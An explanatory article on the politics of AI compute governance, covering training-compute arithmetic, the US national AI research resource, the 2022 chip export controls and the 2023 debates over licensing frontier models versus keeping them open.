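# Limits on AI Computing Power and Demands for Wider Access to It: The Political Conflict

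## What computing power is and why two camps want opposite things from it

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity to do the arithmetic needed to train AI models and to run them each time someone uses them. Specialised chips supply most of it, and a few companies own most of those chips. Frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability, need more chips than almost anyone outside those companies can afford.

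Since about 2018, two camps have made demands about computing power, or compute. People who fear dangerous AI want governments to track, license or cap the compute used for the most advanced models. Universities, open-source developers, smaller countries and critics of the large technology companies want more compute for themselves, or want its current owners to have less control over it. Some governments have tried to satisfy both camps with a hybrid package that restricts compute for the most advanced models and pays for wider access below that level. The question behind many laws, export rules and treaty drafts is whether such a package can work for both.

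### Chips, clusters and FLOP

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built to draw images and which do many simple calculations at once. One costs tens of thousands of dollars, and demand exceeds supply, according to *Topic Overview* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Developers use fast links to join thousands of chips inside a data centre into a cluster, which works as one system. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure capacity in H100-equivalents. This is the number of Nvidia H100 chips, the leading model of 2023, that would supply the same capacity. World capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and has reached 17.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

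During training, chips process enormous amounts of text or images and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions improve. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far less arithmetic per request, but there are billions of requests, so most AI compute goes to running models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload. A limit on training can therefore leave most everyday use unaffected, and a country whose chips are only good enough for inference can use AI without being able to build much of it.

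The unit for counting the arithmetic is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition. A chip's speed is a number of FLOP per second. A model's training compute is a total, the whole number of FLOP that went into training it, and there are two standard ways to estimate that total. One starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

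A token is a fragment of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The 6 comes from what happens to each parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, so 2 FLOP, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about 4 more. (Some models switch on only part of their parameters for a given token, and then only the active ones count.) The other estimate starts from the hardware:

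training compute ≈ chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is often between 30% and 50%, because the chips spend some of their time waiting for data and for one another.

Under the first formula, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so at 40% utilisation it performs about 4 × 10¹⁴. Ten thousand H100s would finish the training in about 18 days, while a hundred would take about five years.

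That gap has widened more because of spending than because of engineering. Sastry and colleagues report that from 2010 the training compute of notable models doubled about every six months, while computing performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more, so those whose budgets stayed flat fell behind even if they had good ideas.

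### Why regulators reach for the chips

An AI model has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Sastry and eighteen co-authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and elsewhere argued that compute is the easiest of the three for governments to control. They noted that not all of them endorsed every proposal in the paper. Their argument rests on four properties of compute.

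Computing power is detectable because large AI clusters have held tens of thousands of chips and drawn dozens of megawatts, in buildings the size of several football fields that needed permits and a power connection. It is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two people cannot use the same capacity at the same moment. Published algorithms are hard to restrict, and many people can use them at once. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Computing power is also quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, whereas nobody has a good way to count talent.

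Last, very few companies supply computing power. Stanford HAI reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. A government with influence over two or three of these firms can affect what every other country can buy.

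Sastry and colleagues list several weaknesses in the argument. A satellite image can reveal a data centre but not which models are inside it. Training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and a narrow model, in biology for example, might be dangerous at a small scale. As algorithms and hardware improve, a given capability takes less and less specialised equipment, so some of today's frontier capabilities will eventually run on chips too ordinary to police.

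A government might want to act before a model is trained, rather than only punish misuse afterwards, because running one copy of a finished model takes little compute compared with training, and once someone has published or stolen the parameters, no regulator can find every copy. I think this is the main reason the restriction camp focuses on training compute.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

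Sastry and colleagues sort the uses of compute in governance into visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is building what, for instance by having cloud companies and developers report large training runs or by recording where chips go in an international registry. Enforcement means stopping or punishing those who break the rules. One idea is to build chips with limited links to each other, so that a buyer could not connect enough of them for a very large run. Another is to make a risky run impossible unless several parties consent.

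Allocation means changing who has compute and what they use it for, and both camps draw on this idea. The paper distinguishes "negative redistribution", which makes chips harder for certain countries to get, from "positive redistribution", which ensures that certain countries get them. Both kinds depend on the concentrated supply chain. If a handful of governments can decide who receives chips, they can refuse a rival, and they can also reserve a share for a university or for a poor country at a subsidised price.

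The two demands conflict even though they share an origin. The paper discusses an annual quota on AI chip production as a way to slow progress. A quota would probably raise prices, and the buyers who already struggle to afford compute would feel that first. The demands also conflict over safety. Officials who fear misuse will prefer to see chips in countries with strong institutions, but those countries are mostly rich, so the precaution deepens the inequality that positive redistribution is meant to reduce. Sastry and colleagues concede this tension in a footnote, but it deserves more space because much of the later dispute is about it.

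They do outline a compromise that would exempt small-scale compute from the controls and subsidise socially useful work, with oversight. This is close to the hybrid package.

### Five degrees of restriction

The mildest restriction is reporting, which lets a developer train any model but requires it to tell the government. US Executive Order 14110 required this in 2023 for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about sixteen times as many as the run in the calculation above. Licensing is stricter because the developer needs permission before training starts. Critics argued that licences would keep out competitors, centralise power and let the largest firms shape the rules.

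Chip tracking monitors hardware rather than models. In the registry version, makers and resellers record every transfer in a ledger that auditors can check. A newer version, location verification, establishes where a chip is. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, assesses location verification as a tool against smuggling. Tracking alone doesn't prevent anyone from getting a chip. It ranks above licensing here because it affects owners who may never train a frontier model and makes the harsher measures workable.

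Export controls do deny chips, and since 2022 the United States has barred sales of the most advanced ones to China and other countries of concern. But smugglers have evaded the ban, bringing over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025 according to an estimate Tavenner cites in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

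For a frontier developer in California, a compute cap is the most severe of the five, since it fixes an amount that nobody may exceed, whatever they report and whatever safeguards they have. A university in a country under export controls would rank them differently, because a cap set at the frontier might never affect its work, while the export controls prevent it from buying the chips it would have bought.

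### Four demands under one name

The other camp wants access to compute to spread more widely among institutions or countries. This demand is usually called "compute equity," a term that covers at least four different requests.

Academics want computing power for research. Their compute has grown much more slowly than industry's. Sastry and colleagues link this to professors leaving for companies, which leaves fewer people to train doctoral students and reduces independent checking of companies' claims. Of the four requests, this is the easiest to meet, because a public cluster or a grant of cloud time directly supplies the compute they lack.

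Open-source developers want to be free to train models and release their weights, the parameters that anyone can then download and run. Cheaper compute helps them, but it does not make up for being unable to get a licence. They also disagree with the restriction camp on principle, because the release they value makes a model impossible to control. A hybrid package can suit them only while the threshold for restrictions stays well above what they want to build.

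States want computing capacity under their own control. A government that relies on foreign data centres is exposed to espionage, sabotage, price rises and political pressure, so subsidised time on someone else's cluster may not address its main worry. Having a data centre at home may not give it control either. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares where AI supply-chain activities take place with where the firms behind them are headquartered. Swiss firms have links to nine positions in the chain, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnamese firms have links to one, while Vietnamese territory hosts four. The report points out that neither kind of connection establishes government control by itself.

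AI ethics advocates want less corporate control, and some also want less AI. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Advocates who object to that concentration see publicly funded cloud credits as a subsidy to the companies responsible for it, and Sastry and colleagues agree that credits can reinforce the biggest providers. An advocate who objects to AI's energy use, or to the spread of the technology itself, could welcome a cap and oppose the public cluster that comes with it, whereas a hybrid package assumes that people will accept the cap to get the cluster.

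### Where the compute is

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) mapped the national side of the dispute. They studied six large cloud providers, three American (Amazon, Microsoft, Google) and three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent). From the providers' websites and customer interfaces, they listed every cloud region, meaning a group of linked data centres in one area, as of October 2023, and noted which Nvidia chips customers could rent there. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101, in 30 countries, offered GPUs. They then interviewed ten experts from policy, research and the cloud companies about the pattern.

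| Group | Best chips for rent in October 2023 | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 or H100, suited to training | 17 | United States, China, India, France |
| Compute South | V100 of 2017, suited mainly to running models | 13 | Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Switzerland |
| Compute Desert | None | All others | Norway, Qatar, every African country except South Africa |

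Lehdonvirta and colleagues use the map to show which countries can regulate AI as well as which can build it. A Compute North country could demand an audit before a model is trained on its soil. A Compute South country can at most control which systems run locally, and a poor country in the Desert has few prospects of using compute to govern AI at all. Because countries differ so much in their ability to regulate through compute, smaller states have a reason to distrust the restriction camp's preferred tool even when they share the fear of dangerous AI.

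The census counted regions, not chips, and left out Google's own processors, private clusters and government machines, so some of its results are odd. Finland falls in the Desert although it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 GPUs. Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips, is in the Compute South. China had more GPU regions than the United States, 27 against 22, but none of them offered the H100.

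Estimates of capacity are much more lopsided. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's October 2026 analysis of customs and production data. All other countries combined received about 18%. Their individual shares are harder to find, but in a May 2025 count of clusters, Epoch AI described Germany, Japan and France as marginal. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026) reports that people in nearly 150 countries use AI.

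The experts in the census had two main explanations for the American lead. One is that new chips may reach the United States first and spread later, in which case the gap should narrow. The other is that early demand drew the big clusters there and economies of scale keep them there, since a developer abroad can send a training job to an American data centre with little loss of speed. Recent figures fit the second explanation better: 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reported that the American share of new compute was 78% in the first half of 2026. However, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions about its own country figures that many clusters are open to customers elsewhere, so their location does not establish who uses them.

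### Three questions for every attempt

A hybrid package contains one promise to people who want limits on computing power and another to people who want wider access to it. Readers can test whether both promises were kept by asking three questions.

1. Did the restriction survive? A limit counts if it became law or binding policy and stayed in force at something like its original strength. Many proposals lost their strictest clause on the way, and some lost everything.
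2. Did anyone deliver the access? An announcement or an empty statute is not enough. There has to be money, working hardware, and time on it for the people who were supposed to benefit.
3. Did objectors change position? The theory behind the package is that access buys consent, so some opponent should have moved to support, or at least to neutrality, because of what the package offered. An opponent who went quiet after legislators weakened the restriction is evidence of a different bargain.

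## Universities ask for public computing, 2018 to 2022

American universities were lobbying Congress for access to computing power in 2020, about three years before proposals to license large training runs became a public issue.

Universities based their case on growth figures that Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI reported in 2018. The compute used to train the largest AI models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which multiplied it by more than 11 each year. Before that it had doubled about every two years, or grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, in line with Moore's law, the long-run trend in chip performance. Later estimates put the doubling time at six months, which is slower but still means compute quadruples each year.

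### Who gained from deep learning

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) tested whether this growth had pushed anyone out of research. They collected 171,394 papers published at 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019 and grouped them by the authors' employers. A paper counted toward a group if at least one of its authors worked for an employer in that group.

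Ahmed and Wahed took as their turning point 2012, the year a neural network trained on GPUs surprised most of the field by winning the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Deep learning, the method behind the winning entry, then took over AI research but had much less effect on other branches of computer science. This let them use 47 conferences in those branches to estimate what would have happened at ten AI conferences without deep learning. Their technique, the generalized synthetic control method, combines data from those 47 conferences into a synthetic version of each AI conference, which must closely match the real one up to 2012. The gap between the two after 2012 is the estimated effect of deep learning.

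| Group | Estimated change in papers per AI conference per year | Average papers per conference per year, all 57 conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | +44 | 23 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 | 67 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | No significant change | 35 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | No significant change | 32 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 | 20 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 | 22 |

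Much of the elite universities' gain came from papers written with companies. Top-50 universities published about 26 more papers per conference each year with a company co-author, compared with about four more for universities ranked 301 to 500. Ahmed and Wahed's main result held up when they ran the same test on software engineering conferences, where they found no jump, and when they used 2009 as a false break date.

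The evidence that AI research became more concentrated is stronger than the evidence that compute was the reason. Deep learning also made large datasets and trained specialists more valuable, and companies had more data and could outbid universities for specialists. To isolate the effect of compute, Ahmed and Wahed compared the words in paper abstracts. Companies and elite universities wrote more about GPUs, while lower-ranked universities wrote more about computational cost and older methods. Ahmed and Wahed also ran a regression on OpenAI's annual compute figures, but there is only one figure per year for the whole field, so anything else that rose after 2012 would fit about as well. They still concluded that governments might have to provide a "national research cloud".

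Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) later measured the compute itself in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. In a dataset of 650 notable models, they called a model large-scale if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. Academic labs built about 65% of the large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, industry-only teams built 81% of them. In papers at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, a leading venue for AI research, groups with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful as other groups' hardware.

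Public supercomputers had not closed the gap in computing power between universities and industry. The largest model that an academic team had trained on unlabelled data, a protein model called ProtT5-XXL, was trained on Oak Ridge National Laboratory's supercomputers, but it used less than 1% of the compute of industry's largest model. Money was one obstacle, and another was that universities seldom employ the specialist engineers that big clusters need. Some academics also prefer questions that need little compute, so the unmet demand is somewhat smaller than the hardware gap suggests.

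Besiroglu and colleagues worried most about a lack of scrutiny. They estimated that, among 94 NeurIPS papers presenting new models, all-industry teams were 32 percentage points less likely than all-academic teams to release their code. They wanted public compute to go first to work that companies neglect, including research on safety, security and how models reach their outputs. People who want limits on frontier AI could support this use of public compute, since it would fund outside checks on the companies they worry about.

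### From a research cloud to a federal plan

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI led the campaign. The institute worked through 2020 with 22 top computer science universities and lawmakers from both parties, according to its *National Research Cloud*. Stanford belonged to the top-50 group that had gained ground since 2012, but that gain depended on company co-authors, which gave Stanford a reason to want its own computing.

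Congress put the idea into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, part of that year's defence bill, which became law on January 1, 2021. The act funded no computers, but it required the National Science Foundation (NSF), which finances much of American academic research, to set up a task force to judge whether a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) was feasible and advisable, and to draw up a plan. The task force first met on July 29, 2021, according to Digital Watch's *US National AI Research Resource Task Force holds first meeting*. Its twelve members came equally from government, universities and private organisations, and included Fei-Fei Li, co-director of the Stanford institute, and Andrew Moore, who ran AI at Google Cloud.

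In January 2023, the NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* put the cost of the proposed national research resource at $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would buy computing, data, software and training, in three rounds of $750 million, one every two years to keep the equipment current. An independent operator would receive $55 million to $65 million a year to run the system day to day.

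The intended users were researchers, teachers and students at American universities, non-profits and public agencies, along with small firms that held federal research grants. Other companies would get only limited access, for work in the public interest. A newcomer could ask for about $1,000 worth of computing, enough for a class of students for a semester, and hear back within two weeks. Panels of other researchers would review larger requests.

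The task force wanted NAIRR to be able to train demanding models as well as serve many small users. But NAIRR's budget came to about $430 million a year, less than half a percent of the roughly $93.5 billion in private AI investment that the task force reported for 2021. That budget could have helped universities study large models and build modest ones, but it could not have enabled them to match the leading companies.

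### AI Now's objection

Some critics of the technology industry opposed the project from the start. In October 2021 the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research institutes that study technology's effects on society, urged the task force to recommend against shared computing altogether.

They argued that only the large technology companies could supply computing at the scale NAIRR needed, at least in the short to medium term. The government would therefore rent from the firms whose dominance it wanted to reduce. Those firms also own the software tools and working environments that shape how people do AI research, so scientists would depend on them for more than hardware. A national research programme built on their services would make the companies harder to regulate. FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech* quotes Meredith Whittaker,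 AI Now's co-founder, who called the proposal "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech".

Critics could quote the campaign's own leaders. John Etchemendy, Li's co-director at Stanford, had told *Science* that building a supercomputer centre would be "a huge mistake" because it would be obsolete within a few years. He thought the cloud companies were doing the innovation.

AI Now and Data & Society also doubted that research needed so much compute. They pointed to discriminatory outputs from large models, the surveillance involved in collecting training data and the carbon emissions from training. Lawyers, historians, anthropologists and community groups had done much of the work of exposing such harms, and they lacked funding, not GPUs. The two institutes proposed spending the money on scholarships, fellowships in federal agencies and public forums where affected communities could influence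 whether and how anyone used AI.

Four Stanford-affiliated authors replied in The Hill with *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?*. They wrote that private companies already held power over AI research and that this power would become more concentrated without a research cloud. They proposed credits for commercial clouds at first, while the government built public machines for the long term. Many universities had found commercial services three to eight times as expensive as running their own systems. The government also had experience with supercomputers, including Summit at Oak Ridge, which was the world's most powerful from 2018 to 2020.

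Summit is evidence against AI Now's claim that no public alternative was plausible, although it too ran on chips from private suppliers. The rest of the reply is weaker because it compares a research cloud with doing nothing, whereas AI Now had compared it with spending the same money on something else.

The task force rejected the call to stop, judging NAIRR both feasible and advisable. To avoid relying on a single kind of supplier, it proposed a mix of university centres, federal laboratories and commercial clouds, coordinated by an operator outside government. A committee of senior agency officials would choose the suppliers through regular funding competitions. The task force also proposed an ethics board with members from advocacy groups, yearly training for every user on privacy and civil rights, and tools to monitor energy use.

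The plan thus took up AI Now's concerns about ethics but did not resolve its main objection. Cloud companies could compete for the money, and the task force left their share to be decided later. Sarah Myers West, who had signed the 2021 letter, was still sceptical in April 2024, after the NSF had opened a pilot (Marketplace, *Who benefits from a national AI program?*, 2024). Based on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts in several countries, Davies and Vipra reached a similar but more conditional view in *Computing Commons* (2025). They warned that vouchers for commercial clouds may simply subsidise the incumbents, and that government-provided AI clusters can also entrench monopolies unless governments intervene in the market.

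### A safety objection to the same plan

Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit, supported NAIRR but worried about what its users might build. In June 2022 they asked for more review as a project's compute grew (Heim and Anderljung, 2022, *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*). Users with a small allocation would describe their work, sign a code of conduct and accept spot checks. Those with a very large one might face outside audits, deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, and rules on publication.

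They chose compute as the trigger because more of it tends to produce more capable models, whose uses are hard to predict. A drug discovery tool, for instance, could help someone design toxic substances. They suggested setting the tiers at fractions of the compute used for the best current models and varying them by field. Their proposal put a compute threshold inside an access programme more than a year before the US government adopted one for private developers.

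The two objections call for different remedies. If the government built its own machines and let researchers train whatever they liked, AI Now would have less reason to object to subsidies, but Heim and Anderljung would have more reason to worry about misuse. Renting from Amazon under strict project reviews would have the opposite effect. The harm AI Now warned about from large models was mostly discrimination in areas such as housing, hiring and public benefits. A system trained with far less compute than any high threshold can cause that harm.

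They also differ over how researchers should get access to models. Heim and Anderljung wanted NAIRR to offer large models through an application programming interface (API), which lets people query a model without receiving a copy of it. They estimated that one such study, of anti-Muslim bias in OpenAI's GPT-3, had probably needed less than $100 of compute, while training Google's PaLM had cost $9 million to $23 million. Much outside scrutiny therefore depends more on a company's permission than on access to a computing cluster. But Heim and Anderljung also suggested that NAIRR might compensate developers for that permission, which would send still more public money to the companies AI Now wanted to weaken.

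The task force's final plan made open source the default for products developed with federal funds, with exceptions for small businesses and protected data. Heim and Anderljung, by contrast, had warned that releasing some models openly could lead to misuse.

### The chip controls of October 2022

On October 7, 2022, three months before the task force published its plan, the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Exporters needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse, for any chip that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the rate at which it could exchange data with other chips. The second affects how well a chip works in a large cluster. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both limits. The department also restricted chipmaking equipment and parts for Chinese supercomputers. It justified the controls by citing human rights abuses and China's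 military use of advanced computing.

Nvidia responded within weeks with the A800, a version of the A100 with links slow enough to stay below the second limit. The US government tightened the rules a year later.

The export controls and the research cloud both drew on rivalry with China. A government that treats compute as a national advantage can consistently fund it at home and deny it abroad. The task force had told Congress that Chinese authors had overtaken Americans in citations of AI journal articles, and it reserved NAIRR for users in the United States or affiliated with American organisations. AI Now and Data & Society had complained in 2021 that talk of a "tech cold war" was helping to win support for the project.

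The licence requirement affected academics in China differently because it covered universities as well as weapons laboratories. Besiroglu and colleagues found that Chinese research organisations had trained a notable share of the large models built outside industry. Government-sponsored labs such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence gave these organisations unusually generous funding and compute. Some of the researchers affected by the controls therefore already had the kind of public support that American universities were still requesting.

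## Licensing proposals and the objections to them, 2023

Neither the research cloud nor the chip controls of October 2022 required American companies to ask permission before training a model. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the controls came in. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked senators to create an agency that could refuse licences to AI companies, including OpenAI.

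### Who would have needed permission

At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on May 16, 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would write. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said he would first create a federal regulator to license AI projects above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke those licenses, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. Registration could mean only a duty to report, so the written testimony left room for a much milder rule than the one he described at the hearing.

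Altman told the subcommittee that a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide who needed a licence, though he preferred testing for particular capabilities. He also said he did not want to slow down small companies, open-source models or researchers working at a smaller scale. Six days later OpenAI proposed an international authority to inspect the most advanced projects. Under its proposal, companies and open-source projects below a significant capability threshold would not need licences or audits.

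The senators were receptive. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Lindsey Graham compares AI to nuclear power, since nobody can simply build a reactor, and Altman agrees that an agency should license his tools. The law firm Pillsbury listed Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as also supporting a new agency. The main dissent came from another large company, IBM. Its representative, Christina Montgomery, said that existing regulators could handle most of the regulation and that rules should depend on how people use AI.

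Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) worked out the idea in far more detail. Markus Anderljung had already asked for projects on the national research cloud to be reviewed more strictly the more compute they used. Seven of the paper's 24 authors listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft as an affiliation, and not all 24 endorsed every claim.

"Frontier AI Regulation" treated licensing as the strictest of several options, after voluntary certification and a regulator with the power to fine. A developer would need a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, much as a drug company must test a drug before selling it. It might need another to develop the model, because thieves could steal a model before its release and a company could use one internally without releasing it. To get a development licence, the company might have to secure the model against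 theft and assess the risks before training began.

Anderljung and colleagues meant their proposal only for general-purpose models that could do severe harm, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They excluded narrow models, even dangerous ones such as a system for designing toxic compounds, because more targeted laws could deal with them. They thought no model in use in 2023 had reached the dangerous level, and that licensing those models might be excessive.

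In September, Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, published a one-page framework for legislation. Under the framework, an independent oversight body would license companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Licence holders would have to test models before deployment, manage risks and report incidents, and the body could audit the companies.

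| Proposal | Who needs a licence | When | From whom | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May | Developers above a capability threshold | Development and release | A new federal agency | Everyone below the threshold |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July | Developers of general-purpose models that could do severe harm | Wide deployment, possibly development | Not specified | Narrow models and less capable general ones |
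| Blumenthal and Hawley, September | Developers of models like GPT-4, or of models for high-risk uses | Not specified | An independent oversight body | No explicit exemption |

The senators' version would have covered systems trained with much less compute. The senators named GPT-4, which was already on sale, as an example of a model that would need a licence. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while Anderljung and colleagues gave 10²⁶ as an example of a possible threshold. A start-up selling facial recognition would also have needed a licence, despite using a tiny fraction of that compute.

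### The case for keeping models open

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, commented on a draft of the Anderljung paper and was thanked for it. He then turned his review into *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), which attacks the whole approach. Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that it will never cause harm. He argues that a regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore keep people away from the model itself and let them use only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT.

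People inside the company still have the full model. They can study its parameters, retrain it for new tasks and use it to build its successor, so their lead over everyone else grows. Licensing makes that lead harder to challenge, because a newcomer needs permission to build anything as good as the best existing model. The licensing board decides who may own what could be the most powerful technology, so the companies have a strong incentive to try to control it.

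Howard also thought that secrecy would make AI less safe. Computer security specialists have long distrusted systems whose safety depends on hiding how they work, because outsiders cannot inspect them for flaws. If only a few companies are allowed to build advanced models, everyone also depends on the same few systems and is exposed to their weaknesses.

He proposed regulating the use of AI by punishing people who do harm with it, requiring disclosure when someone connects it to sensitive infrastructure, and strengthening the security of likely targets such as machines that print DNA. He argued that training a model cannot be harmful in itself, because a model does nothing until someone uses it.

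The objection's point about full access holds up well, since no safety rule gives the public the access that a company's own staff have. Its other points are weaker. Anderljung and colleagues proposed matching restrictions to a model's assessed risk, with no extra restrictions if it seemed very unlikely to cause severe harm, and did not ask for a guarantee of safety. Rules on use also work much better on hospitals and banks than on criminals or hostile governments.

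Howard's claim that nobody could enforce limits on training was weaker still. He expected that volunteers could pool their gaming cards over the internet to train large models. Training a frontier model requires much faster links between chips than home connections provide, and no leading developer has built such a model on volunteers' machines.

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, opened its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* for signature at the end of October, and more than 1,800 people signed it. The signatories accepted that criminals can abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary ones. They argued that public access allows independent research, helps regulators examine large systems and makes it easier for new companies to enter the market. They also warned that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power.

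Mozilla's president wrote in *AI Insight Forum*, his submission to a Senate forum that November, that a restrictive licensing regime would make a few dominant companies the gatekeepers of AI (Surman, 2023). But he disagreed with Howard that the law should not regulate development. Some faults, including prejudice and a tendency to invent facts, enter a model during training, and its developer is usually better placed to fix them than a customer is. Surman therefore wanted duties for both developers and the people who deploy their models, with lighter duties for small non-profit projects.

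### The ethics objection

Critics who studied discrimination, surveillance and labour objected instead to the focus on powerful future systems. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded to an open letter that had called for a six-month pause on training the largest models. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, their 2021 paper, had covered the harms of large language models. They said that talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers, taking other people's data, flooding the public with synthetic media and concentrating power. They wanted regulation, starting with a requirement that companies disclose their training data and how they built their models.

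Their argument was as much about time and influence as about the odds of extinction. A legislature can hold only so many hearings. If it spends them on a future catastrophe, the experts it calls will mostly be people who build frontier models, and those people will help define the danger and the remedy. The May hearing gives this some support. When Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules, Altman declined but offered to recommend people. However, the hearing was not all about catastrophe, as Blumenthal's opening remarks dealt with housing discrimination, voice cloning and lost jobs.

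Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) came close to this position in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, arguing that the history of technology gives more reason to fear the people who control a technology than the technology itself. On that view, a licence does little good because it certifies the people who pose the danger. Howard's co-authorship shows how much the two groups of critics had in common in 2023. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and Joy Buolamwini, known for her research on bias in facial recognition, also signed Mozilla's statement, alongside people from Meta, the French developer Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

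AI Now and Howard disagreed about what should replace licensing. In April 2023 AI Now and dozens of researchers urged the European Union to regulate general-purpose models during development as well as in use, whereas Howard wanted nearly the opposite.

They also disagreed about whether open models spread power. In August, David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Open (For Business)* that open models mostly do not. Someone who downloads a model's weights still needs chips, data and skilled workers to do much with them, and a few large companies control most of the chips and the main software tools. Those companies also benefit when outsiders improve their models for free, and they can use the word "open" to ask for lighter rules. Surman conceded part of this, warning that powerful commercial interests could co-opt open source.

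Cheap time on a public computing cluster, with no licensing requirement, would give open-source developers most of what they asked for. Whittaker had called the national research cloud a subsidy to Big Tech. In her view, the same cluster could make matters worse, and a licence aimed at biological weapons would do nothing about a biased hiring system.

### How the safety side answered

Supporters of licensing replied that hardly anyone would need a licence. The cost of computing supports this, at least for 2023. An H100 achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs roughly $140 million, or a third of what the task force wanted to spend each year on the entire national research cloud. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that 10²⁶ FLOP was perhaps more compute than anyone had yet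 used to train a model. They added that a developer who can afford that much compute can also afford to comply, and suggested subsidies for smaller organisations that still struggled.

But the exemption could narrow. The authors suggested that the threshold might fall as algorithms improved, which would bring in smaller developers. They also saw that someone could publish a model just below the threshold and others could train it further until it crossed. As a possible response, they proposed minimal requirements on the open release of some models below the threshold. Open-source developers therefore had reason to fear that rules for frontier models would spread to them.

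The safety side's best argument was that nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a model it runs on its own servers can change or withdraw the model. Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Anderljung and colleagues called open release an important public good, but wanted developers to hold back potentially dangerous models until they could show that release was safe. Security researchers similarly keep a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has a fix.

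Closed models have weaknesses too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed safety training from an OpenAI model through the company's own paid service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, also points out that open weights are one of the few ways a country without training chips can run AI under its own control. He argues that without them, users will turn to foreign clouds or to tools nobody monitors. He expects more users to stay under oversight if they have subsidised access to monitored clouds, although people determined to evade it would still do so.

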